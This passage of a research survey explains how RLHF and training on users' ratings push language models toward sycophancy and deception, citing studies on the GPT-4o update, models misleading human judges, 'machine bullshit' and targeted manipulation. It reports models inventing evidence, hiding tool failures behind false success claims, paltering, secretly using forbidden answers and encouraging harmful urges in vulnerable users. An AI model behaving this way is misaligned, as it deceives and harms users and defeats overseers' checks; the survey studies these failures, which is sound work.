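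The algorithm still needs to know those beliefs. Lang and Forré show that it can use a substitute model with different features, as long as the substitute can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building the substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. Lang sketched a version of this in the discussion of the earlier paper by Lang and colleagues, in which a small reward predictor reads those representations. During training, the model would receive only what the evaluator saw, so that the feedback matched its input. Afterward, it would evaluate the full record. This remains a proposal, and it depends on the predictor generalizing correctly to cases that no person could have judged.

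Li and colleagues doubt that handwritten belief models can handle the open-ended work of language-model agents. Their experiments also show how strong the incentive can be. In one task, three small language models answered questions using a search tool, and could also use a forbidden source that contained the correct answers. They used the forbidden source less than 1% of the time before training, and almost every time after ordinary reinforcement learning for task success. The share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero.

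Most of this was rule-breaking that the reward didn't register, and the models did little to disguise it. But in 5% to 15% of cases, they also presented the forbidden answers as the results of ordinary searches, which comes closer to deceptive inflation. The researchers had deliberately made the shortcut available, so the figures don't measure how often agents find one in normal use. Their remedy is to train a critic that reads the full record, with a verifier to check its accusations. This lets the evaluator see more of what happened, so it can work only where a full record exists and the critic can understand it.

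*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers the reverse problem, where the system observes a user's words and clicks but not their beliefs or goals. A reward model that uses only the latest observation may then treat two different situations as the same. Estimating the hidden state from the whole interaction can help if the estimates are accurate enough.

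An agent sometimes has to limit what a person sees in order to serve them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants whose only goal is to serve the person, and finds that even an optimal one must sometimes interfere with the person's observations, including in some cases where the person also acts optimally. In other cases, the assistant interferes to learn what the person wants, and it no longer needs to if the person can state their preferences. Giving people more information can also make an AI less willing to accept correction. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which models when an AI lets a person switch it off, shows that a better-informed person can sometimes give the AI a reason to defer less.

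Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so an assistant can influence the log only through what it does to the computer. Their model leaves out agents that write the observation themselves, a case that matters a great deal for language models. They mention one example, an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the balance is growing when it isn't. A rater who can't check a chatbot's claims is in much the same position as the owner of those savings.

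## How preference training increases sycophancy

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. For example, if a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising and adds that they think it does, a sycophantic assistant says yes, although this is false. An evaluator can approve of a wrong answer because it agrees with them, even after reading every word of it.

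Sycophancy is unusual among the faults of language models because it often gets worse during preference training, which is meant to improve their behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains that the reward model first learns the raters' preference for agreement, and optimization against that reward model then amplifies it.

### How agreement earns reward

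When a user's question comes with a false belief, an answer can agree with the belief or correct it. Raters' comparisons between the two kinds of answer determine which kind the reward model scores higher. Under the choice rule that RLHF uses, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log odds that raters prefer the first to the second. If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and their logarithm is about 0.4, so the agreeing answer's reward is about 0.4 higher.

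Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging these log odds over all such mixed pairs. They prove that this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers if the choice rule describes raters exactly and there is enough data. If the rule is only roughly right, a positive bias still guarantees a positive gap as long as the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's error.

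Even if raters choose agreement in most comparisons, the reward model may not score it higher on average, because the average also depends on how lopsided each comparison is. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other one in ten are blatantly false and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores agreeing answers slightly lower on average.

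Raters who like agreement will reward an answer that endorses one user's view on taxes and an answer that endorses another user's opposite view. Because this bias favors whichever side the user is on, balancing the political opinions in the training data doesn't remove it.

### Why raters might prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analyzed existing human preference data and found early evidence that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

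Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it feels more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the user's mistake and reward the answer that matches their own opinion. If shared mistakes explain much of the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this kind of feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, but they don't test it.

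Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a different source of bias: raters' condition while they work. Some annotation work involves distressing material, and raters under sustained strain might come to prefer answers that give strong, immediate reassurance, whether or not those answers endorse anyone's belief.

As with the raters who misjudged the robot hand, more labels wouldn't correct the bias if strain usually pushed raters the same way. Suppose half the labels come from strained raters who choose the more reassuring answer 70% of the time, and half from raters with no preference. The overall rate is 60%, which again gives a reward gap of 0.4. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't expose the problem either, because raters working under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

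This is still a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and less of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers.

### How optimization amplifies the bias

During RLHF, the policy earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model, which here means the model as it was before this stage. The training objective is

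average reward − (1/β) · KL(policy ‖ base model).

KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's. The strength of optimization is β, and as with the cost limit β in robot planning, a higher value lets the optimizer go further. For a question x and an answer y, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus reweights the base model's answers by a factor that grows exponentially with their reward.

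Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The central theorem gives the change in the share of agreeing answers:

share after − share before = Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z.

The covariance is taken over the base model's answers. The proof needs only a few steps:

1. Under the new policy, the average of A is the base model's average of A · exp(β · r), divided by Z.
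2. Z is itself the base model's average of exp(β · r).
3. Subtracting the old average of A therefore leaves the average of a product minus the product of the averages, divided by Z. The difference between those two averages is the covariance.

Agreement becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. If optimization is weak, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, and the condition reduces to agreeing answers earning more reward on average than correcting ones.

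Because A is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the base model's share of agreeing answers, m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting answers.

Suppose 40% of the base model's answers agree with the false belief and the rest correct it. Each agreeing answer gets a reward of 0.4, and each correction gets 0. At strength 5, m₁ is exp(2), or 7.39, and m₀ is 1, so Z is 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.56. The share of agreeing answers rises by 0.24 × 6.39 / 3.56 = 0.43, from 40% to 83%.

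| Optimization strength β | Agreeing answers, starting from 40% | Agreeing answers, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 7% |
| 10 | 97% | 36% |

The raters here chose agreement in only 60% of mixed comparisons, yet at strength 10 the model agrees almost every time. The last column shows how confidence protects a base model. If the model hardly ever endorses the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. This protection weakens under stronger optimization because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor, whatever the starting odds.

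The simple condition on average reward can mislead when optimization is strong. In the earlier case with one blatantly false answer in ten, agreeing answers had a lower average reward than corrections, so very weak training would reduce agreement slightly. But above a strength of about 0.1, agreement increases, and at strength 5 it rises from 40% to 82%, because training has removed the blatant answers, which raters disliked, and multiplied the tactful ones.

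Strong optimization can reduce sycophancy even when weak optimization increases it. Shapira and colleagues describe a case where this happens because agreeing answers get higher rewards on average, but a few corrections get exceptionally high rewards.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy further. The system writes N answers to each question and shows the user the one with the highest reward. The change in agreement is then

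share after − share before = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where U is the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher than this one. As N increases, the choice depends more and more on which kind of answer is common at the very top of the ranking.

Unlike the exponential formula, this one uses only the order of the rewards, so a gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.4. In the worked example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the system shows a correction only if all N answers are corrections. The share of shown answers that agree is therefore 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is 64% for two answers, 87% for four and 99% for ten. In practice, some corrections outscore some agreeing answers, so the share rises more slowly with N.

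A confident base model is again safer but not immune. If 1% of its answers agree with the false belief, choosing the best of ten raises that share to about 10%.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to test how often rewards favor agreement. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure, and in others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

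On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest. On most prompts, though, the corrections scored higher, so optimizing the reward should make a model more truthful there.

The researchers then divided the prompts by whether agreement earned a higher reward. A different language model wrote N answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned more and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

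The best-of-N result mainly confirms the mathematics, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The 30% to 40% figure is more informative, but the instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their content. The researchers didn't control for length or tone, and they acknowledge that reward models may have preferred the encouraging style of the agreeing answers. Some questions also contained no real mistake, such as one in which the user asked for the assistant's favorite color and suggested blue.

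### A penalty for agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from their raters, they can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing sycophancy:

1. Require that the trained policy agree with a false belief no more often than the base model does.
2. Among the policies that meet this requirement, choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.
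3. That policy scales down the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor. The relative probabilities within each group stay as RLHF set them, so the model keeps whatever else it has learned about writing a good answer.
4. Scaling down those probabilities has the same effect as subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. Setting the share of agreement equal to the base model's gives λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if ordinary RLHF wouldn't have increased agreement.

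In the worked example, λ is 0.4 at every strength, which exactly cancels the reward gap. With the blatant answers included, the penalty at strength 5 is 0.38, even though the average reward gap is slightly negative. A designer who looked only at average rewards would have concluded that no penalty was needed.

The correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce the sycophancy already in the base model. If the base model endorsed the false belief 40% of the time, the corrected model will too. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper derives a version with a single λ that holds average agreement at the base model's level. Sycophancy can still increase on individual prompts.

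Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty themselves. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing the best of N answers. It is still unclear how much of RLHF's other benefits such a penalty preserves in practice.

Applying the penalty also requires detecting agreement and identifying which beliefs are false. An assistant can agree implicitly, for instance by accepting the way a question is framed, and a detector may classify this as neutral. Training against an imperfect detector would reward the forms of agreement it misses, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

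### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

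The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 lower than corrections, and user ratings score them 0.4 higher. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, agreeing still lowers the model's reward by 0.16. If they make up 60%, agreeing raises it by 0.12, and training starts to reinforce agreement. The effect switches from negative to positive when user ratings reach about 43% of the total, even if users' preferences stay the same.

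These ratings also come from the people who asked the questions, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy. Such ratings could even reward a model for manipulating only the users who respond well to manipulation.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. In a small user trial, thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the update based on the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call". *30th April 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

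Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models already had "an entire section" against sycophancy. He found it concerning that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

The episode fits the theory, but it can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. The model's standing instructions may also have contributed. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the rollback, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery.

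### How often models side with users

Many people ask AI models for personal advice, and their questions may have no factually correct answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, therefore measures how often models affirm what users have done or plan to do. The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice and compared the answers with replies from Reddit users and professional columnists.

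*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports as its headline result that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The detailed results in the October 2025 preprint show that this is a difference in percentage points. Among replies that took an explicit position, humans affirmed the user in 39% and the models in 77% to 94%. The models' average was 87%, more than twice the human rate.

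These percentages exclude replies that took no explicit position, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's answers. Counting those replies, GPT-5 explicitly affirmed the user in 39% of its replies and humans did so in 12%. Two of the smaller open models affirmed the user about as often as humans did.

The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it may seem, because the models had to give a one-word verdict, and random verdicts would have favored the poster half the time. When the models could answer freely, the figure was 56%.

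In a third test, users described potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent some documents. Again counting only responses that took an explicit position, the models endorsed 47% of the actions on average. The rate was 22% for a small Qwen model, 29% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 57% for GPT-5 and 71% for DeepSeek-V3. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a rate at the top of that range.

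### What sycophancy does to users

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified, and had told both to be polite.

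| Outcome | Imagined conflict, written reply | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, on a 7-point scale | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, on a 7-point scale | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The table shows the difference between the effects of the approving and disapproving versions. Its first column comes from an experiment in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. They also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one.

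Participants nonetheless rated the approving answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. The first stage of the theory requires ratings like these. A company that trained on them would be rewarding its model for making people surer of themselves and less willing to apologize.

People trusted the same reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it, but it changed their judgment just as much either way. They also didn't seem to notice the bias. After the live chats, 7% of those who had talked to the approving version described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% for the disapproving version.

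The comparison probably overstates an ordinary chatbot's effect, because the alternative was a chatbot set up to find fault. Part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism or giving in to it. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval. But they also found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations, endorsed participants' actions at rates much closer to the approving version's than to the critical version's.

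### Current models

The tests of the 11 models ended in August 2025, when GPT-5 was the newest of them. Companies have released newer models since, so these figures don't measure how sycophantic today's assistants are. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and that it would let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when users seemed to like the model. Such tests should work better on factual questions, where a tester can check the answer, than on questions with no answer key, such as whether someone owes their sister an apology.

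## Experiments on whether models learn to mislead the people who rate them

A model can win approval for a wrong answer without flattery, by arguing well for it, inventing evidence or hiding a failure. To test whether approval training teaches models to do this, researchers need tasks with known answers. They also need to compare the same model before and after training, because its faults may predate the training. For example, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an early study found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but a later check did not find it in OpenAI's models of that kind.

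### Judges with a few minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for its choice. Judges saw the full text and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on tests they wrote themselves.

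The 35 story judges were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 program judges were engineering and computer science students. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

No person rated answers during the training itself. The researchers used three stand-ins:

- A task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on earlier arguments about such stories.
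- A general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, judges had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong answers the judges accepted |
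|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

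The theory of partial observation does not settle which of the judges' errors would produce this unearned approval, but these figures allow an estimate. Let A be the increase in wrong answers accepted and R the increase in right answers rejected, both per 100 answers. If correctness stayed exactly the same, approval rose by A − R and the error rate by A + R. With the task-specific reward, A − R is 6.0 and A + R is 15.6, so A is about 11 and R about 5. The same calculation gives an A of about 8 and an R of about −1 for the general reward, and about 14 and 0 for programs.

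So the extra approval came almost entirely from wrong answers. The judges also rejected more right answers in the task-specific case, which approval training gives no reason to expect. The arguments in that case may have become a worse guide to the truth.

Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. In the three cases, 71%, 76% and 90% of individual judges did worse, and those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

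The judges' comments suggest that before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward it stuck to its choice and made up more convincing evidence. Its programs used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges found them hard to read and relied on tests instead. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its tidier layout made its mistake easy to spot.

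As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and judges' acceptance of wrong ones rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the misleading behavior.

The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

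### What the reward model could not see

Wen and colleagues presented their paper in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The next year, the conference's blog track published a critical reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026). The three had wanted to build on the experiment. When they reran the original code on the story task with the general reward, they also found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

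They traced this to two faults in the setup:

1. The reward models never saw the story. They scored an argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could reward only how convincing it sounded.
2. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the story. The code cut each text to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o, which Chandna and colleagues used as a checker, found that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the answer.

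In the earlier notation, o contained almost none of the information that separates a right answer from a wrong one. The reward therefore could not favor true answers, and the model usually had no way to find them, so it could learn little besides persuasive writing.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. They switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because the old one couldn't read such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

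A further run restored both faults but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. This undercuts the reanalysis's claim that the two faults entirely explain the original pattern, though it does show that the pattern is fragile. The test is also strict, because it counts reward hacking only if accuracy falls. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance also gains unearned approval, and only a study with people could show whether its arguments fool anyone.

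One of the original results is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the model could do little except persuade. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, correctness improved. If that run used the same shortened stories, the stories must still have contained some useful clues. GPT-4o had judged whether a shortened story settled the question unambiguously, which is a stricter test.

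The reanalysis's new training runs covered only one of the three cases, the story task with the general reward, and involved no human judges. The researchers say they did not do more partly because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. They expect the same problem with the task-specific reward model because it had the same blind spot.

The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

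### What the two sides still accept

A longer version of the reanalysis includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate a rater with no time to check a long text. They add that cutting off inputs is common in popular training software, though the leading companies probably have the resources to avoid it. They also point out that they never told the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They think the deception of the human judges counts as unintended because the reward models' flaws differed enough from the judges' own.

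Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentioned neither choice, even though it claimed to be important because the behavior emerged from ordinary training. The earlier studies that withheld stories from judges also gave the judges help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories. Real raters do approve work they haven't had time to check, but a company that wants a model to answer questions about a document will normally let it read the document.

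Both sides accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. The reanalysis calls this "clearly true" in theory and says it has already happened in real products through training on users' ratings, possibly including the GPT-4o update. It also remains true that judges who had the story in front of them accepted more wrong answers from models trained on a reward computed without the story. The dispute is about how often ordinary training produces models that mislead people, and the story task provides little evidence on that.

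### When the model has the facts

A model that has seen only a tenth of a story usually doesn't know the answer, so it can't be hiding it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that did have the relevant facts. The study used two small models from an earlier shopping-assistant experiment, in which RLHF had rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The customer sees only prices and asks about a feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant also sees a product list, which may say that the cheapest item has the feature, say that it doesn't, or not mention the feature.

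| What the list told the assistant | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b, and the other model's were similar. The three situations were equally common, so the table also shows how often the list confirmed the assistant's claim that an item had the feature. Before RLHF, it confirmed 87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8), or 73%, of these claims. After RLHF, it confirmed 39%, only slightly more than the 33% that a customer could expect without asking.

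The title borrows a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom bullshit is speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. To measure this, Liang and colleagues compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They estimate its belief by asking a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gives to each option. The Bullshit Index is then

index = 1 − |r|, with r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ · √(q(1 − q)).

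Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is the same average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, q is the share of statements it claims are true, and r is an ordinary correlation. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when the two are barely related.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%.

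| What the model claims | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The first two are true and the last two false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The first two are false and the last two true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| The first and last are true and the others false | 0 | 1 |
| All are true except the last | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The second model lies about everything and still gets the lowest score, because its claims depend on its beliefs as strongly as an honest model's do. The index is designed this way because a liar, unlike a bullshitter, pays attention to the truth. A low index therefore doesn't prove that a model is honest. The index also can't score a model that calls every statement true, because there are then no statements to average for μ₀.

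After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. That is plausible, but it depends on the multiple-choice answers accurately reflecting what the model believes.

They also looked for subtler tricks, including paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements. A salesperson palters by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Paltering became more common after RLHF, and the associated drop in a score for how well the purchase served the customer grew from 0.49 to 0.89. This made it the most harmful of the four tricks they measured after training, ahead of claims made without evidence.

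The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false claims. Paltering is much harder to judge than whether a product list mentions an OLED screen. A language model did the labeling, and people who labeled the same kinds of text agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Training on users' ratings

Companies can also train models on ratings from a product's users, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this might do. They started with a safety-trained model and had a second language model play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. They counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained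 the model on both groups, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
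| Politics | Reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations. The researchers saw the same trend in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The booking setting closely resembles the earlier example of an assistant that hides error messages, except that the user's only account of what happened comes from the model. Users gave the model low ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. They rated it before they could get to the theater and find out that they had no ticket.

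### Harm aimed at a few users

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. This is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, where many people would value an unwelcome truth, so the researchers made most users in those conversations respond sensibly. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful urges, it learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

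Some invented numbers show how such a small group can matter. Suppose encouraging a harmful urge gains 1 point of reward with the 2% and loses 1 point with everybody else. A model that can't tell users apart would lose 0.96 points on average by doing it. Now suppose some trait shows up in the profiles of 90% of the vulnerable users and 1% of the others. A user with that trait is vulnerable with a probability of

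0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.65,

so encouraging users who have it gains 0.29 points on average. If only 1% of users were vulnerable, the probability would fall to 0.48 and the model would need a clearer sign.

The vulnerable users in the experiment were easy to identify because their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But in follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model also learned to use an arbitrary cue, giving harmful replies more often to people who liked red than to people who liked blue. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to infer a user's type from the conversation, it gave harmful replies to 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

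### Safeguards that backfired

The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the model's harmful behavior in therapy-style conversations fell only a little. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, however, which would have misled a developer relying on them into thinking the problem was getting better. The tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, since they often showed little change even when all users rewarded bad behavior, and none when only 2% did.

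The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers had told the filter model that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still missed much of this behavior.

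The filter removed one way of earning a good rating, but users still gave bad ratings to responses that told them about the error. The model therefore learned the next easiest way to avoid the subject. A filter's effectiveness is limited by how well it recognizes these other ways of avoiding the subject.

### How far to trust simulated users

All the ratings in this experiment came from simulated users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of these users reward harmful answers, and they acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action then enjoyed it. The study therefore shows how training on such ratings affects a model, but it can't show how often real users give them.

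Their main defense of the simulation is the 2% result. If training can find and exploit a tiny minority, the simulation doesn't have to describe most people accurately. This is a good argument for therapy-style conversations, the only setting where they tested a small minority, but it depends on vulnerable users being recognizable. The booking result needs fewer assumptions about psychology, because anyone who can't see the error may thank the assistant for a booking that doesn't exist.

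Williams and colleagues thought the human study by Wen and colleagues made their own results more credible. They expected that study to be a conservative guide to what training on real users' ratings would do. Micah Carroll, who co-led the simulated study, later helped write the reanalysis that found the faults in the human study. The story task now provides much less support than it seemed to in 2024, so the programming task is the main human evidence.

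More recent work has measured sycophancy in current assistants, though it doesn't isolate the effect of training. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares models reached through the programming interface, which researchers often use, with the same models in their public chat interfaces. Its measure of moral sycophancy was about twice as high in the chat interface for ChatGPT-5.3 (45% against 20%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (38% against 22%) and Gemini 3 Flash (21% against 11%). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it was about half as high (43% against 82%). Tests through the programming interface can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the sycophancy that chat users encounter.

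### Paid raters and end users

Training on paid raters' judgments and training on users' ratings both reward approval, but they let a model exploit different weaknesses. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer. As Williams and colleagues explain, it can therefore exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters, such as a lack of time or a missing document. Users reveal much about themselves in conversation, and the assistant may also have a stored profile of them. The difference is smaller when paid raters hold the conversations themselves, because they then reveal information about themselves too.

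An employer can also choose its raters. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the story task and kept 35, after dropping people who were often wrong, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20. A company can't dismiss its most trusting customers, and it would have to identify them to leave out their ratings. An employer can also pay raters more for being right, but a user who presses thumbs-up has no particular reason to check the answer first.

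Paid raters often know less about the subject than the user does, and when they all lack the same information, they make the same mistake. A model that exploits such a mistake will mislead users in general, so anyone who checks its answers carefully has a fair chance of noticing.

Harm aimed at a few users is easier to miss. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of its users and good ones to the rest. A test with no user profiles may never trigger the behavior. But someone who read 100 randomly chosen real conversations would have an 87% chance of finding at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), if they could recognize it. For this reason, Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those the model trained on. Their automated judge was good at detecting harm when the model openly encouraged violence or theft, but often missed it when the model merely steered someone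 away from a booking.

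## Training models to write answers that a checker can follow

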